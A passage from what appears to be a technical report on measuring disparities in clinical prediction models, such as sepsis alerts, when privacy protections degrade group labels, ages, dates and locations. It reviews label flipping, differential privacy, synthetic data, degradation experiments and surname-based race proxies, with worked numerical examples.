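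They also prove that a model has exactly equal error rates across the true groups if and only if it has equal rates across the noisy ones. With enough patients, the uncorrected gap of 9 points is therefore proof that some disparity exists, but it is a poor estimate of its size. A hospital that tolerates gaps of up to 10 points would pass this model if it forgot to apply the correction.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, prove that randomly flipping group labels never enlarges the largest gap in outcome rates between groups, as long as every wrong label is equally likely. Without correction, the largest measured gap may therefore understate the true one but not overstate it. The same algebra applies to miss rates.

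Inferred race rarely meets the first condition, for the reasons given in the previous section. A more accurate proxy does not necessarily help. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi and Beutel, 2021) found that a classifier that guesses group labels more accurately is not always more useful for estimating disparities.

### How uncertainty grows as flips approach one half

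The totals in the table above are averages. In a real release, chance makes them a little higher or lower, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies those deviations. For a flip probability p the divisor is 1 − 2p, which falls to zero at one half. The next table gives approximate results for the 1,000 patients, with margins that include ordinary sampling error:

| Flip probability | Disparity before correction | Disparity after correction, with 95% margin |
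|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 20 ± 7 points |
| 0.1 | 13.3 points | 20 ± 9 points |
| 0.2 | 8.8 points | 20 ± 12 points |
| 0.3 | 5.4 points | 20 ± 18 points |
| 0.4 | 2.6 points | 20 ± 35 points |
| 0.5 | 0 points | No correction possible |

If each label is flipped with probability 0.2, the auditor needs about three times as many patients to match the precision of true labels, and at 0.4 about 28 times as many. At 0.5 the labels are random, so any model looks perfectly fair, as Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) point out in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*.

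Mozannar and colleagues suggest treating the noise as a reduction in the number of labeled patients. In this example, flipping each of the 1,000 labels with probability one third gives a margin of about 21 points, the same as revealing the true labels of 100 randomly chosen patients. Flipping with probability 0.2 is therefore more informative than revealing one label in ten, and it lets every patient deny the label on file.

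The correction also depends on using the right probability. Suppose the hospital flipped labels with probability 0.2 but the auditor assumes something else:

| Assumed flip probability | Estimated patients in B | Estimated misses in B | Estimated disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 275 | 62.5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.2 | 200 | 60 | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 140 | 58 | 31.9 points |
| 0.3 | 50 | 55 | Impossible |

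Assuming 0.3 gives more misses than patients, so the auditor would notice the mistake, but the other two wrong assumptions produce believable figures. The hospital can prevent these errors by publishing the probability, or by giving the true number of patients with the outcome in B. If the auditor knows that this number is 200, they can solve 320 = 200 + 600p to get p = 0.2.

### What the flips protect

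Local differential privacy adds noise to each person's record before the recipient sees it. With parameter ε (epsilon), any released label can be at most e^ε times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of another. If labels are flipped with probability 0.2, a member of group B is labeled B with probability 0.8, and a member of the other group is labeled B with probability 0.2. The ratio is 4, so ε is ln 4, or about 1.4.

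If 20% of these patients are in B, a patient's probability of being in B rises to 50% when the label is B and falls to 6% when the label is A.

More groups require more noise for the same ε. In the standard method, a label stays correct with probability e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε), where k is the number of groups. At ε = ln 4, this probability is 80% for two groups but 50% for five racial categories.

The flip probability can also differ between groups. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh looked for the two-group rule that shrinks the gap in outcome rates the most at a given ε, because their aim was to train fairer models on the altered data. Applied to the miss rates here with ε = ln 4, their rule turns half of A's labels into B and one eighth of B's into A. The released disparity is then 4.9 points, compared with 8.8 under equal flips. An auditor who knows both rates can still recover the truth:

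Missed patients in B = (92.5 − 0.5 × 140) / 0.375 = 60

But the divisor has fallen from 0.6 to 0.375, so the result is less certain. A rule designed to make training data look fairer is a bad choice for an audit, which is meant to find the gap.

### Why rare groups are hard to recover

*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) gives an example in which a group of 100 people has ten times the relative noise of a group of 10,000. If both groups were in one file with randomized labels, the ratio would be about 100, because most of the noise in a small group's total comes from people who were moved into it when their labels were flipped.

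Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients with the outcome are in group C. After each label is flipped with probability 0.2, about 212 patients are labeled C, and 196 of them are not in the group. The corrected size of the group has a standard error of about 21 patients, so its 95% range runs from −21 to 61. The standard error would also be 21 for a group of 200, where it matters much less. To audit a group as small as C, a hospital needs a different method, such as calculating a table from the true labels.

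### Ages near the edge of a band

The same logic applies to jittered ages, but the chance of a wrong label depends on how close a patient is to the edge of an age band. Suppose a data holder adds a whole number from −2 to +2 to each age, with equal probability. In the Boston sepsis table, whose youngest band ends at 33, a 33-year-old has a 40% chance of moving into the next band, a 32-year-old has a 20% chance, and anyone aged 31 or younger has no chance.

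Jittering therefore moves few patients out of wide age bands. If every year of age has the same number of patients, about 3% of those in the band from 34 to 69 end up outside it, compared with 24% of those in a five-year band.

Reversing age jitter is harder than reversing flips. The auditor can write one equation for each released age, since the expected number at 34 is one fifth of the true total for ages 32 to 36. But a surplus of patients at 40, 45 and 50 with an equal shortage at 41, 46 and 51 would almost cancel out in these totals, because most runs of five ages include one age with a surplus and one with a shortage. The auditor therefore has to assume that patient numbers and miss rates change smoothly with age.

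Treating each band as a group with a single flip probability doesn't solve this, because it breaks the first condition of Mozannar and colleagues. Patients near the edge of a band are more likely to change bands, and their miss rate may differ from the rest of the band's. The data holder can avoid this by redrawing the noise until each patient stays in the original band, or by adding the true band as a separate column.

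The oldest age group has few patients, and many others are slightly younger, so jitter can move more patients into the group than out of it. Among the 100 patients aged 90 or over in the earlier example, 20 were 95 or older. Suppose that 15 were 93, 10 were 94, and 5 each were 95 and 96. Jitter of up to two years then moves an average of 7 younger patients into the 95-and-over group and 3 members out of it. The released group has an average of 24 patients, and about 29% of them are under 95.

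Public databases often hide these ages altogether. The intensive care database that preceded MIMIC-IV moved the birth dates of patients over 89 so far back that they appear to be more than 300 years old, according to *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. Researchers have dealt with such records in different ways:

- *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* left out every patient who reached 90 during the period covered.
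- *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* gave these patients random ages, drawn separately for men and women from an older release that still had some of the true ones.

The random ages did no harm in that study because its models did not use age. In an audit, they would hide any trend in the miss rate above age 89. A patient's random age is unrelated to whether the model missed that patient, so every age above 89 would have about the same expected miss rate.

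### Dates that move together

Shifting all of a patient's dates by the same amount preserves the intervals between them, including age at admission if the birth date is also shifted. *SPHN Connector*, a Swiss tool for preparing hospital data, picks one random offset for each patient and applies it to the dates of birth, admission and diagnosis.

Other methods break the link. *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* compares three:

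| Method | Age at admission | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| One offset for all of a patient's dates | Exact | Exact |
| The same, plus a second offset for the birth date | Jittered | Exact |
| Different offsets for birth, death and hospital stay | Jittered | Exact |

An auditor should therefore ask whether the birth date moved with the other dates, and how far they moved. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders* describes American records in which each patient's dates moved back by 1 to 31 days. If a data holder shifted the hospital dates by that much but not the birth dates, about 4% of patients would appear a year younger than they were, and hardly any of them would change age band.

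Even when all of a patient's dates are shifted by the same amount, as in MIMIC-IV, the data no longer show which patients were in the hospital at the same time. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* gives the example of delays on a busy day, which researchers then can't study. An auditor also couldn't test whether a sepsis model misses more patients from one group when the ward is crowded. Knowing the range of the offsets doesn't help, because the auditor would need to know which patients were there together. The hospital could make the test possible by adding a column for the number of patients on the ward at each admission.

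### Displaced locations

The Demographic and Health Surveys, which collect household health data in more than 90 countries, publish an unusually complete rule for location noise. Burgert, Colston and colleagues (2013), in *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy*, describe it and print the computer code. The surveys first give all households in a sampled village or city block the coordinates of its center. The program then moves that point in a random direction by a random distance:

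| Type of area | Maximum distance | Average distance in 40 surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 2 km | 0.96 km |
| Rural | 5 km, or 10 km for a random 1% of points | 2.45 km |

In Burgert and colleagues' case study, the area where a point could lie contained 2 to 18 times as many households as the sampled area.

For an audit by neighborhood, the effect resembles age jitter near the edge of an age band. Under this rule, if a straight boundary separates a richer area from a poorer one, an urban point 500 meters from the boundary has about a 26% chance of landing on the wrong side, and a rural point about 37%. At one kilometer, the chances fall to about 12% and 29%. If neighborhoods were only a kilometer or two across, many points would therefore land in the wrong one, and the miss rates of rich and poor areas would look more alike than they are.

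MEASURE DHS, the project that ran the surveys, warns against measuring the direct distance from a displaced point to a clinic and recommends using distance categories or buffers instead. A buffer is a circle around the point over which the analyst averages a measure such as income. Averaging this way avoids false precision, but it does not restore the contrast between neighboring areas, because the average covers both.

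The program keeps each displaced point within its original survey region, and in some surveys within its original district, by drawing a new point whenever one falls outside. Comparisons between regions therefore contain no displacement error. A hospital could protect an audit in the same way by choosing the comparison areas first and keeping each patient's displaced address in the same area as the real one.

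The surveys also show why the choice of areas has to come first. When a survey includes HIV tests, its staff destroy the original coordinates before releasing the data, so nobody can later repeat the analysis with the true locations.

### Why noise in a model input does more damage

Flipping a group label doesn't change the model's predictions, so the auditor still has the correct list of 140 missed patients and only has to work out how many belong to each group. If the auditor has to rerun the model on noisy inputs, the noise changes which patients are on that list.

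In the earlier example, a rerun with substitute ages shrank the disparity from 20 percentage points to 12.5. Jitter could cause exactly this drop even if every group label is correct. Suppose the model adds points to the risk score from age 65, and 50 patients in A who are exactly 65 trigger an alert only because of those points. With jitter of up to two years, 40% of them fall below 65, and the rerun misses 20 more patients. Suppose also that 25 patients in B are 64 and would trigger an alert if they had those points. Jitter raises 40% of them to 65 or more, so the rerun flags 10 patients whom the real model missed, which narrows the gap further.

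An auditor who knows the jitter rule can rerun the model at every age the patient might have, from two years below the released age to two years above. If the prediction is the same each time, jitter in age has not affected it. For the remaining patients, the auditor can't tell whether jitter changed the alert. Counting them all as hits and then all as misses gives lower and upper bounds on each group's miss rate.

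This becomes laborious when the data holder has altered several inputs. The intensive care dataset behind *RMS*, a system for monitoring patients' breathing, records age, height and weight in five-unit bins. With five possible values for each field, each patient has 125 possible combinations.

*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by changing the order of the steps. The company first runs its model on the true data, then randomizes every column, including the prediction and the outcome. The auditor knows ε and uses it to correct the totals. In tests on census income data, the error grew as ε fell. Most of the paper's comparisons used ε = 10, at which its formula changes a yes-or-no field in only about one of every 22,000 records, so they are weak evidence that the method works with strong privacy.

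Randomizing every column also adds unnecessary noise if only the group label is sensitive. If the group label, the prediction and the outcome are each flipped with probability 0.2, the correction can divide by 0.6 three times, which magnifies some of the noise almost fivefold.

### Noise in published results

Differential privacy can also apply to the results of an analysis, leaving the records unchanged. Mizani, Sheikh and Banerjee (2025) tested this in *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data*, using the records of 22,165 people with asthma in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used regression to estimate how various characteristics related to having an asthma attack within a year, expressing each relationship as an odds ratio, where 1 means no association. They then repeated the regression with privacy noise at 11 values of ε, from 10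 down to 0.01.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio without noise (95% interval) | Odds ratio with noise (95% interval) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-White ethnicity | 1.16 (0.97–1.39) | 1.20 (1.01–1.43) | 5 |
| Chest pain, breathlessness or wheezing | 2.84 (2.51–3.21) | 2.35 (2.10–2.63) | ln 2 |
| Female sex | 1.35 (1.24–1.47) | 0.95 (0.87–1.03) | 0.25 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 1.27 (1.17–1.39) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.1 |

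At ε = 0.25, the higher risk for women disappeared. At ε = 5, a small amount of noise made a previously non-significant result for ethnicity statistically significant. The intervals did not widen to reflect the noise, so a reader who saw only the noisy figure for women would have no warning that it was wrong.

Below ε = ln 2 (about 0.69), the odds ratios varied noticeably with the random seed. Results for rare characteristics became unstable at higher values of ε. In a smaller comparison of matched patients, the odds ratio for chronic kidney disease, which fewer than 1% of participants had, rose from 1.81 at ε = 5 to 5.32 at ε = ln 3 (about 1.10).

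The threshold of ln 2 does not apply to randomized labels, where it would mean a flip probability of one third. Mizani and colleagues put the noise into a regression and note that its effects depend on the sample and study design. Their results are strong evidence that such noise can distort group comparisons in real health records, but they did not measure miss rates.

A reader can't subtract the noise from a single published odds ratio the way an auditor can correct a thousand flipped labels, because the reader has only one draw. Mizani and colleagues warn that researchers could try several seeds and report the result they like. They recommend fixing the seed in advance or averaging over several. Averaging weakens privacy, however, because the values of ε add up. Ten runs at ε = ln 2 guarantee only that the total ε is at most about 6.9, which is much weaker protection than one run provides.

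## Experiments that degrade complete data and repeat the audit

Researchers can measure how data loss affects an audit by starting with complete data. They audit a model, remove or alter part of the data, repeat the audit and compare the results. In the broadest experiment of this kind, Zaccour and colleagues degraded two datasets in five ways.

### Two datasets and three levels of access

The first dataset covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The second covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. The researchers compared Black with White parolees in the first dataset, and White people with a combined group of Black and Native American people in the second.

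They split each dataset at random 100 times, using 70% of the people to train the model and 30% to audit it. The audit on complete data gave a baseline disparity with a 95% interval. They then degraded the audit data and checked how often the new estimates fell inside that interval. They did this for three levels of access:

| What the auditor receives | How the auditor finds the errors | A real audit with similar access |
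|---|---|---|
| A table for each group that counts correct and incorrect predictions | Calculates rates from the counts | A Dutch human rights institute's study of a childcare-benefit fraud model |
| Individual records with the model's predictions, or a way to query the model | Compares predictions with outcomes | ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a reoffending score |
| Individual records and the type of model, but no access to it | Trains a copy on 70% of the records and audits the copy on the rest | A French campaign group's study of a family-benefit fraud model |

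Both models had small racial gaps, so the researchers made a second version of each case to test whether an audit would still find a large gap. They relabeled 95% of people with a positive prediction as members of the disadvantaged group.

In every experiment, the auditor had each person's true race and outcome, or a table calculated from them. The results therefore show what happens when other parts of the data are poor, but they can't show what an auditor loses when the race column is missing. Neither task is a bedside risk model. The insurance audits examined coverage rather than illness and used about 66,500 people each, whereas the Boston sepsis study had 1,049 hospitalizations with sepsis.

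### How often the degraded data gave the same disparity

The next table shows how many estimates of the gap in miss rates fell inside the baseline interval. The auditor had individual records and could use the original model in every case except the noisy tables.

| Data loss | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the people | 70% | 65% | 70% | 69% |
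| 6 weakest of 18 predictors missing | 19% | 0% | 93% | 8% |
| 5% of important values missing in one group | 48% | 21% | 69% | 44% |
| Noisy tables, ε = 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Synthetic data from CTGAN, a neural network | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Synthetic data from PrivBayes, ε = 5 | 0% | 0% | 81% | 0% |

These percentages need careful interpretation because an estimate can fall just outside a narrow interval and still be close to the truth. With a random 30% of the people, sampling error alone would leave about 72% of estimates inside the interval, so the first row shows only the effect of a smaller sample. Getting the direction of a gap wrong is more serious. In the parole model, the true gap in positive predictions was 7 points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, reversed which race had the higher rate.

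Missing predictors matter only if the auditor lacks the original predictions and has to rerun the model. The parole model relies on a few strong predictors, and its audit stayed reliable without five or six weak ones when the gap was small. The insurance model relies on a wider range of predictors, and its audit became unreliable once two or three were missing. Where the true gap was large, missing predictors shrank the estimated gap toward zero.

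For the third row, the researchers deleted values of the five most important predictors, but only in the disadvantaged group. This made small gaps look larger and large gaps look slightly smaller. Averaged over all cases and measures, 72% of estimates stayed inside the baseline interval when 1% of values were missing, but only 6% did when 20% were missing. Privacy rules can cause the same imbalance, because an expert who blanks out rare combinations of fields will blank out more of them in a small group.

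Auditors who had to train a copy of the model did about as well as those with the original when their records were complete and they audited the same number of people. But training uses up most of the records. For the parole model, the auditor would need about 160% more people to get 90% of estimates inside the baseline interval. With one weak predictor missing, an average of only 25% of estimates from the copies fell inside that interval, compared with 60% from the original model.

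Zaccour and colleagues also audited models trained with differential privacy. Accuracy on the parole data fell from 67% to between 62% and 64%, and the audits needed larger samples. Most other results were similar, but when the gap was large, missing predictors did more damage than in the ordinary models.

### Why noisy tables usually kept the disparity

To protect a table, the data holder adds a random amount to each count. Each person appears in only one cell, so adding or removing a person changes one count by one, and a little noise is enough to hide that change. Zaccour and colleagues used Laplace noise, whose standard deviation here is √2/ε. At ε = 1, a typical count changes by one or two people.

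The effect on the 1,000-patient example, where the true disparity is 20 points, is easy to calculate. These approximate margins include ordinary sampling error, which accounts for 7 points by itself:

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise in each count | 95% margin for the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 patients | 7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.8 patients | 7 points |
| 0.1 | 14 patients | 13 points |
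| 0.05 | 28 patients | 23 points |

Flipping each patient's label with probability 0.2, or an ε of about 1.4, gave a margin of 12 points. A noisy table with the same ε adds less than a tenth of a point to the 7-point margin. The hospital adds noise once to each of four counts, whereas flipping adds noise to each of 1,000 records. To produce the table, however, the hospital must know the true labels and calculate the table itself, and the auditor must trust that it did so correctly.

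The experimental results match this arithmetic. With the full audit samples, 84% of estimates on average were inside the baseline interval at ε = 0.05 and 95% at ε = 0.1. With only 1,000 people and ε = 1, the share fell to 20% for the large insurance gap and 52% for the large parole gap. The noise contributed almost nothing to this drop, since sampling error alone would give about 19% and 52%.

The noise affects small groups more, though less than one might expect. At a miss rate of 30%, it outweighs sampling error only in groups with fewer than about 6 patients who have the outcome when ε = 1, and fewer than about 550 when ε = 0.1. For an audit, adding noise at ε = 1 is much better than suppressing counts. In the study one-tenth the size, a minimum count of 11 hid both groups' misses, whereas publishing all four counts with this noise would have widened the margin of error from 21 points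 to about 24.

A noisy table covers only the question chosen in advance. An auditor who wants to know whether the disparity is worse at night, or among patients with a particular diagnosis, needs another table, and each new table uses up more of the total ε. Zaccour and colleagues therefore recommend such tables for public reporting, but not as a replacement for individual records. They also want the data holder to disclose the sample size and ε.

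### Why synthetic data tended to erase it

To make a synthetic dataset, a program learns patterns from the real records and generates records of invented people that follow the same patterns. The auditor can then run any analysis without seeing a real patient's record. Zaccour and colleagues tested four such programs, generating 100 synthetic samples with each. When the real gap was large, no estimate from the synthetic samples fell inside the baseline interval.

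Besides adding noise, a generator can lose the connections between columns even when it copies each column accurately. Suppose it preserves the number of patients in group B (200 of 1,000) and the number missed (140), but not the link between group membership and being missed. It will spread the misses evenly, giving B about 28 and A about 112. Both miss rates are then 14%, and the disparity disappears. A lost connection always pushes the disparity toward zero, whereas noise in a table is equally likely to push it up or down.

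PrivBayes, one of the programs, produced nearly the same result, equality, whatever the true gap was. This probably explains its 81% in the table above, because a program that always reports equality would be right by accident if the true gap in that case was close to zero.

The large gaps may have been an unusually hard test because the researchers assigned group labels according to the model's predictions. The labels therefore depended on a complicated combination of predictors, which may be harder for a generator to learn than a natural pattern. But the generators also did poorly on the small, real gap in the insurance data.

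Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They propose that an auditor receive the real data, generate a synthetic version, and delete the original. They tested this at ε = 1 with models for income, reoffending and hospital readmission, and concluded that synthetic data generally preserve fairness properties, because the measures changed by less than 10 points on average. The individual results, all for gaps between women and men, are less reassuring:

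| Model | Measure | Gap in real data | Gap in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, nearest neighbors | True-positive rate | 16.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Income, random forest | Share with a positive prediction | 19.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Income, logistic regression | Positive predictive value | 34.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Reoffending, random forest | True-positive rate | 1.8 points | 8.3 points |
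| Readmission, random forest | True-positive rate | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |

An auditor using the synthetic income data would have missed three large gaps. The close match for readmission, the only medical task, is weak evidence because the original gap was very small. An average change of less than 10 points is too lenient a standard when many of the original gaps were below 10 points.

Yuan and Wang's generator keeps only the strongest links between pairs of fields, and it runs before the model makes its predictions, so it can't learn them. Results improved when the researchers made it keep the link between the group label and the outcome. *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* also found that generators built on counts of field combinations were better than others for preserving and assessing fairness. But PrivBayes uses such counts too, so choosing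 this type of generator doesn't guarantee good results.

An auditor who must use synthetic data should at least ask the data holder to compare the synthetic and real counts for each combination of group, outcome and prediction. If the data holder can release the real counts with noise added, the auditor can calculate the disparity from those instead of the synthetic file.

### Whether missing labels change the recommended remedy

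Some audits end by recommending a way to make the model fairer. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025, revised 2026) removed some of the group labels to test whether that recommendation changes.

The study used US census survey data for four tasks: predicting income, employment, public health coverage and whether a person had moved. For each task, an automated audit compared five options. It could leave the model alone, give some training records more weight, add blended training records in either of two ways, or set a separate threshold for each group. It then recommended the option that did best on a chosen fairness measure. Tomar repeated this for many states, years and random seeds, and hid different shares of the labels:

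| Labels available | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20.1% |
| 50% | 29.5% |
| 20% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 42.2% |
| None | 60.2% |
| All, but rerun with a different random seed | 53.8% |

In the rows with some labels missing, the labels were hidden at random. The recommendation changed somewhat more often when minority groups lost more of their labels than the majority, in 44.6% of comparisons with 10% of labels available. Across all settings, hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit alone changed it in 53.8%.

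The 60.2% figure overstates how often the recommendation changed. Without labels, two of the methods leave the model unchanged. The program chose between these identical models alphabetically and counted a different name as a new recommendation. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

The comparison with reruns also has a weakness, which Tomar acknowledges. Hiding labels left the sampled people unchanged, but rerunning the audit with a new seed changed them, so the 53.8% includes sampling differences that the 37.3% does not. The result supports only the claim that missing labels disturbed the recommendation less than a complete rerun did. It also suggests that the audit was a weak basis for choosing a remedy even before labels were hidden, since its recommendation changed in more than half of reruns.

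Tomar hid labels only from the methods that tried to correct the model. The audit always used everyone's true label to measure the disparities and choose between the options. A hospital without race data could not do this, so the 37.3% figure does not show whether an auditor can measure a disparity without labels, and it is not evidence that missing race data hardly matter.

Tomar proposes that every such audit report nine things:

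| Question | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| What did it compare? | All the options considered; the rule for choosing, including how it breaks ties; and which options gave identical predictions |
| How much does the comparison mean? | How often the result changes in a rerun with complete labels; how many labels were available; and whether some groups lost more of them |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combined groups such as race and sex; accuracy in the worst-served group; and which group that is, with how often it changes between reruns |

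Several of these would be useful in an audit that only measures disparities. A hospital could report how many labels are unknown in each category, and why they are missing, with almost no effort. The rerun with complete labels is harder because it requires data that privacy rules may have removed, so the hospital would have to run it before release.

### When an audit finds nothing

*KAISEN* used simulated patients, so its researchers knew which disparities existed and what caused them, and could check whether an audit found them. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, and did this three times. Each patient had 15 characteristics, such as age, race, income and insurance. The auditor had all of these, but the models did not use them as inputs.

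For each characteristic, the researchers measured the largest gap in true-positive or false-positive rates between any two groups. They also calculated the smallest gap that the smallest group could reliably reveal, given how many of its members had the disease. The table shows five of the 15 characteristics:

| Characteristic | Average largest gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant result |
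|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood deprivation | 54 points | 67 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but reached significance less often, because the smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the disease. Across all 15 characteristics, gap size correlated only moderately with the number of significant results (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable for that characteristic raised the correlation to 0.78.

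The age result is the most relevant to privacy rules. An 11-point gap was not significant for any disease, but the audit could not reliably have detected a gap below 33 points, so reporting "no significant difference by age" would be accurate but give a hospital almost no information.

The detectable gap is only a rough guide, however. Neighborhood deprivation was significant for every disease, even though its average gap was smaller than the minimum given by the formula. One likely reason is that the formula considers only the smallest group, while the test can also detect differences between larger groups. Auditors should report the detectable gap to explain a negative result, but not use it to dismiss a positive one.

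The researchers also tested a tool that tries to explain why a disparity exists. It distinguishes disparities caused by a model's reliance on a misleading input, such as one inflated for disadvantaged patients, from those caused by many wrong diagnoses in one group's records. The tool replaces the suspect inputs with another group's typical values and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether predictions and recorded outcomes disagree more in one group. *KAISEN* calls the suspect inputs proxies, but here they help explain a disparity rather than replace a missing group label.

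With the right inputs specified, the tool gave the correct answer in all 144 cases. When it was given unrelated inputs in 48 cases where the model caused the disparity, it never identified the cause. It reported no material disparity in 36 of these cases and attributed the disparity to wrong diagnoses in the other 12, all without warning. In another 48 cases, both causes were present, but the tool could report only one. It reported wrong diagnoses in 27 and the model in 21.

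An auditor with partly suppressed data could easily make the same mistake. If the hospital removed the misleading input, the auditor can test only the others. A finding of "no problem" should therefore come with a list of the inputs tested and those unavailable.

*KAISEN* also monitored the models over time, checking the gap in successive windows of 1,200 patients. At the middle of three alarm settings, the monitor detected 40 of the 48 deliberately introduced deteriorations, after an average of about 3,000 patients. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated patients, so a setting that works at one hospital may fail at another.

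Finally, the study tested separate thresholds for each insurance group. They narrowed the largest gap in all 48 runs, from an average of 51 points to 22. Tomar found that separate thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both in the population and in the worst-served group, so much of the apparent gain came from making predictions worse for everyone. *KAISEN* used a different rule, which required the model to keep at least 96% of its original accuracy. Tomar's thresholds stayed within one point of the original accuracy in only 1.7% of the cases where they narrowed a gap. With either approach, the hospital would need each patient's group label whenever it used the model.

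### What a test of collapsed ages and places would need

Of the three experiments, Zaccour and colleagues' gives the best evidence of how much degrading real data changes a measured disparity. Tomar measures how stable a recommendation is. *KAISEN* shows how an audit can fail when the truth is known, but its gaps are not estimates for real patients. All three experiments kept the true group labels for measuring disparities, and none merged ages, blurred locations or applied a minimum count.

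The closest test on real clinical data is Movva and colleagues' study of Boston emergency visits, which compared broad racial groups with the narrower ones inside them. It included models trained for the study and two scores that clinicians use at the bedside, the National Early Warning Score and a cardiac arrest score. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) measured how group fairness and accuracy changed under k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness. These methods are closer to a privacy rule, but they alter several fields together, so they don't isolate the effect of merging ages or places. No published experiment appears to have isolated that effect with a clinical risk model and real patient records.

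Such an experiment would need exact ages, including those above 89, and locations more specific than a state. MIMIC-IV and eICU no longer contain exact ages above 89 or the more specific locations, so researchers would have to work where the full records are held. They could run a partial version with MIMIC-IV now by merging exact ages below 90 into wider and wider bands.

These experiments should keep the model's original predictions and change only the group labels, so that any difference in the audit results comes from the labels. A second version could also blur age as a model input and rerun the model. Both versions should apply the rules data holders use: one category for ages 90 and over, state or three-digit ZIP code only, jitter of a couple of years, and no counts below 11. Real releases usually combine several kinds of loss. Zaccour and colleagues tested most kinds one at a time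 and expect combinations to be worse.

The researchers would also need a disparity of known size. They could cancel a random share of the correct alerts for patients over 94, or for those in rural areas, and see whether they could still detect the extra misses in the degraded data. Unlike relabeling people, this leaves the real relationships between age, place and illness intact. They could also test the methods from the previous sections, such as bounds and noise correction, against the known disparity.

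The main obstacle would be sample size. By *KAISEN*'s formula, detecting a 15-point gap takes about 150 patients with the outcome in the smallest group. The three Boston hospitals had 550 hospitalizations with sepsis among all patients over 69, and probably far fewer than 150 among those over 94. Several hospital systems would therefore have to take part, each comparing its full and degraded data before anyone pooled the results.

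## How proxies perform against self-reported race in health data

Many auditors have no true group labels and must estimate race, usually from surname and address (BISG) or with the first name added (BIFSG). Some health records contain names, addresses and self-reported race, so researchers can compare the estimates with what patients reported. Even when a proxy distinguishes people of different races quite well, the disparity estimated from it can still be wrong.

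### How well names and addresses identify each group

The largest comparison covers people who bought health insurance through HealthCare.gov. About a third of the 71.6 million enrollment records from 2015 to 2022 lacked race. In *Imputation of Race and Ethnicity in Health Insurance Marketplace Enrollment Data*, Sorbero, Euller and colleagues (2022) estimated the missing values with a modified BIFSG. They tested the method on 54.8 million records with self-reported race, which sometimes came from the same person's enrollment in another year.

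Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans, has its own version, MBISG, which adds Medicare's existing race code, first name, demographic details and type of coverage to the usual surname and address. The Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Medicare Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (MBISG) File User Guide* (2026) gives its accuracy.

Both sources report the C-statistic, also called the AUC. The last column of the table comes from *Consistency in Self-Reported Race-and-Ethnicity Over Time* (Haas, Martino and colleagues), which compared the answers that the same Medicare patients gave two years apart.

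| Group | HealthCare.gov, modified BIFSG | Medicare, MBISG | Same person's answers two years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Black | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Hispanic | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95–0.97 |
| White | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95–0.97 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Multiracial | 0.68 | Not given | 0.72 |

For the four larger groups, MBISG matches patients' self-reports about as well as patients match their own earlier answers. But an auditor with only names and addresses can't expect the same accuracy, because MBISG starts with a race code. The HealthCare.gov column is a better guide for that auditor, though accuracy there varied with age, from an average of 0.90 for children to 0.97 for people 65 and over.

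Auditors who receive Medicare records may find an older race field instead of MBISG. This field comes from Social Security data and a different algorithm. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, compared it with the race and ethnicity that nursing home residents had reported. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Has Problems with Seeing Race and Ethnicity* (2022), the two disagreed for 3% of Black and 4% of White enrollees, but for 13% of Hispanic, 24% of Asian or Pacific Islander and 35% of American Indian or Alaska Native enrollees.

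### A good C-statistic with a mostly wrong group

Accuracy also depends on where people live. The HealthCare.gov data for New England covered only Maine and New Hampshire. Of the enrollees there who reported their race, 5,687 said they were Black, but the estimated probabilities of being Black added up to 16,035 people. Each Black enrollee could add at most one person to that total, so at least about 65% of it came from people of other races. An auditor who weighted patients by these probabilities would calculate the miss rate for Black patients mostly from patients of other races.

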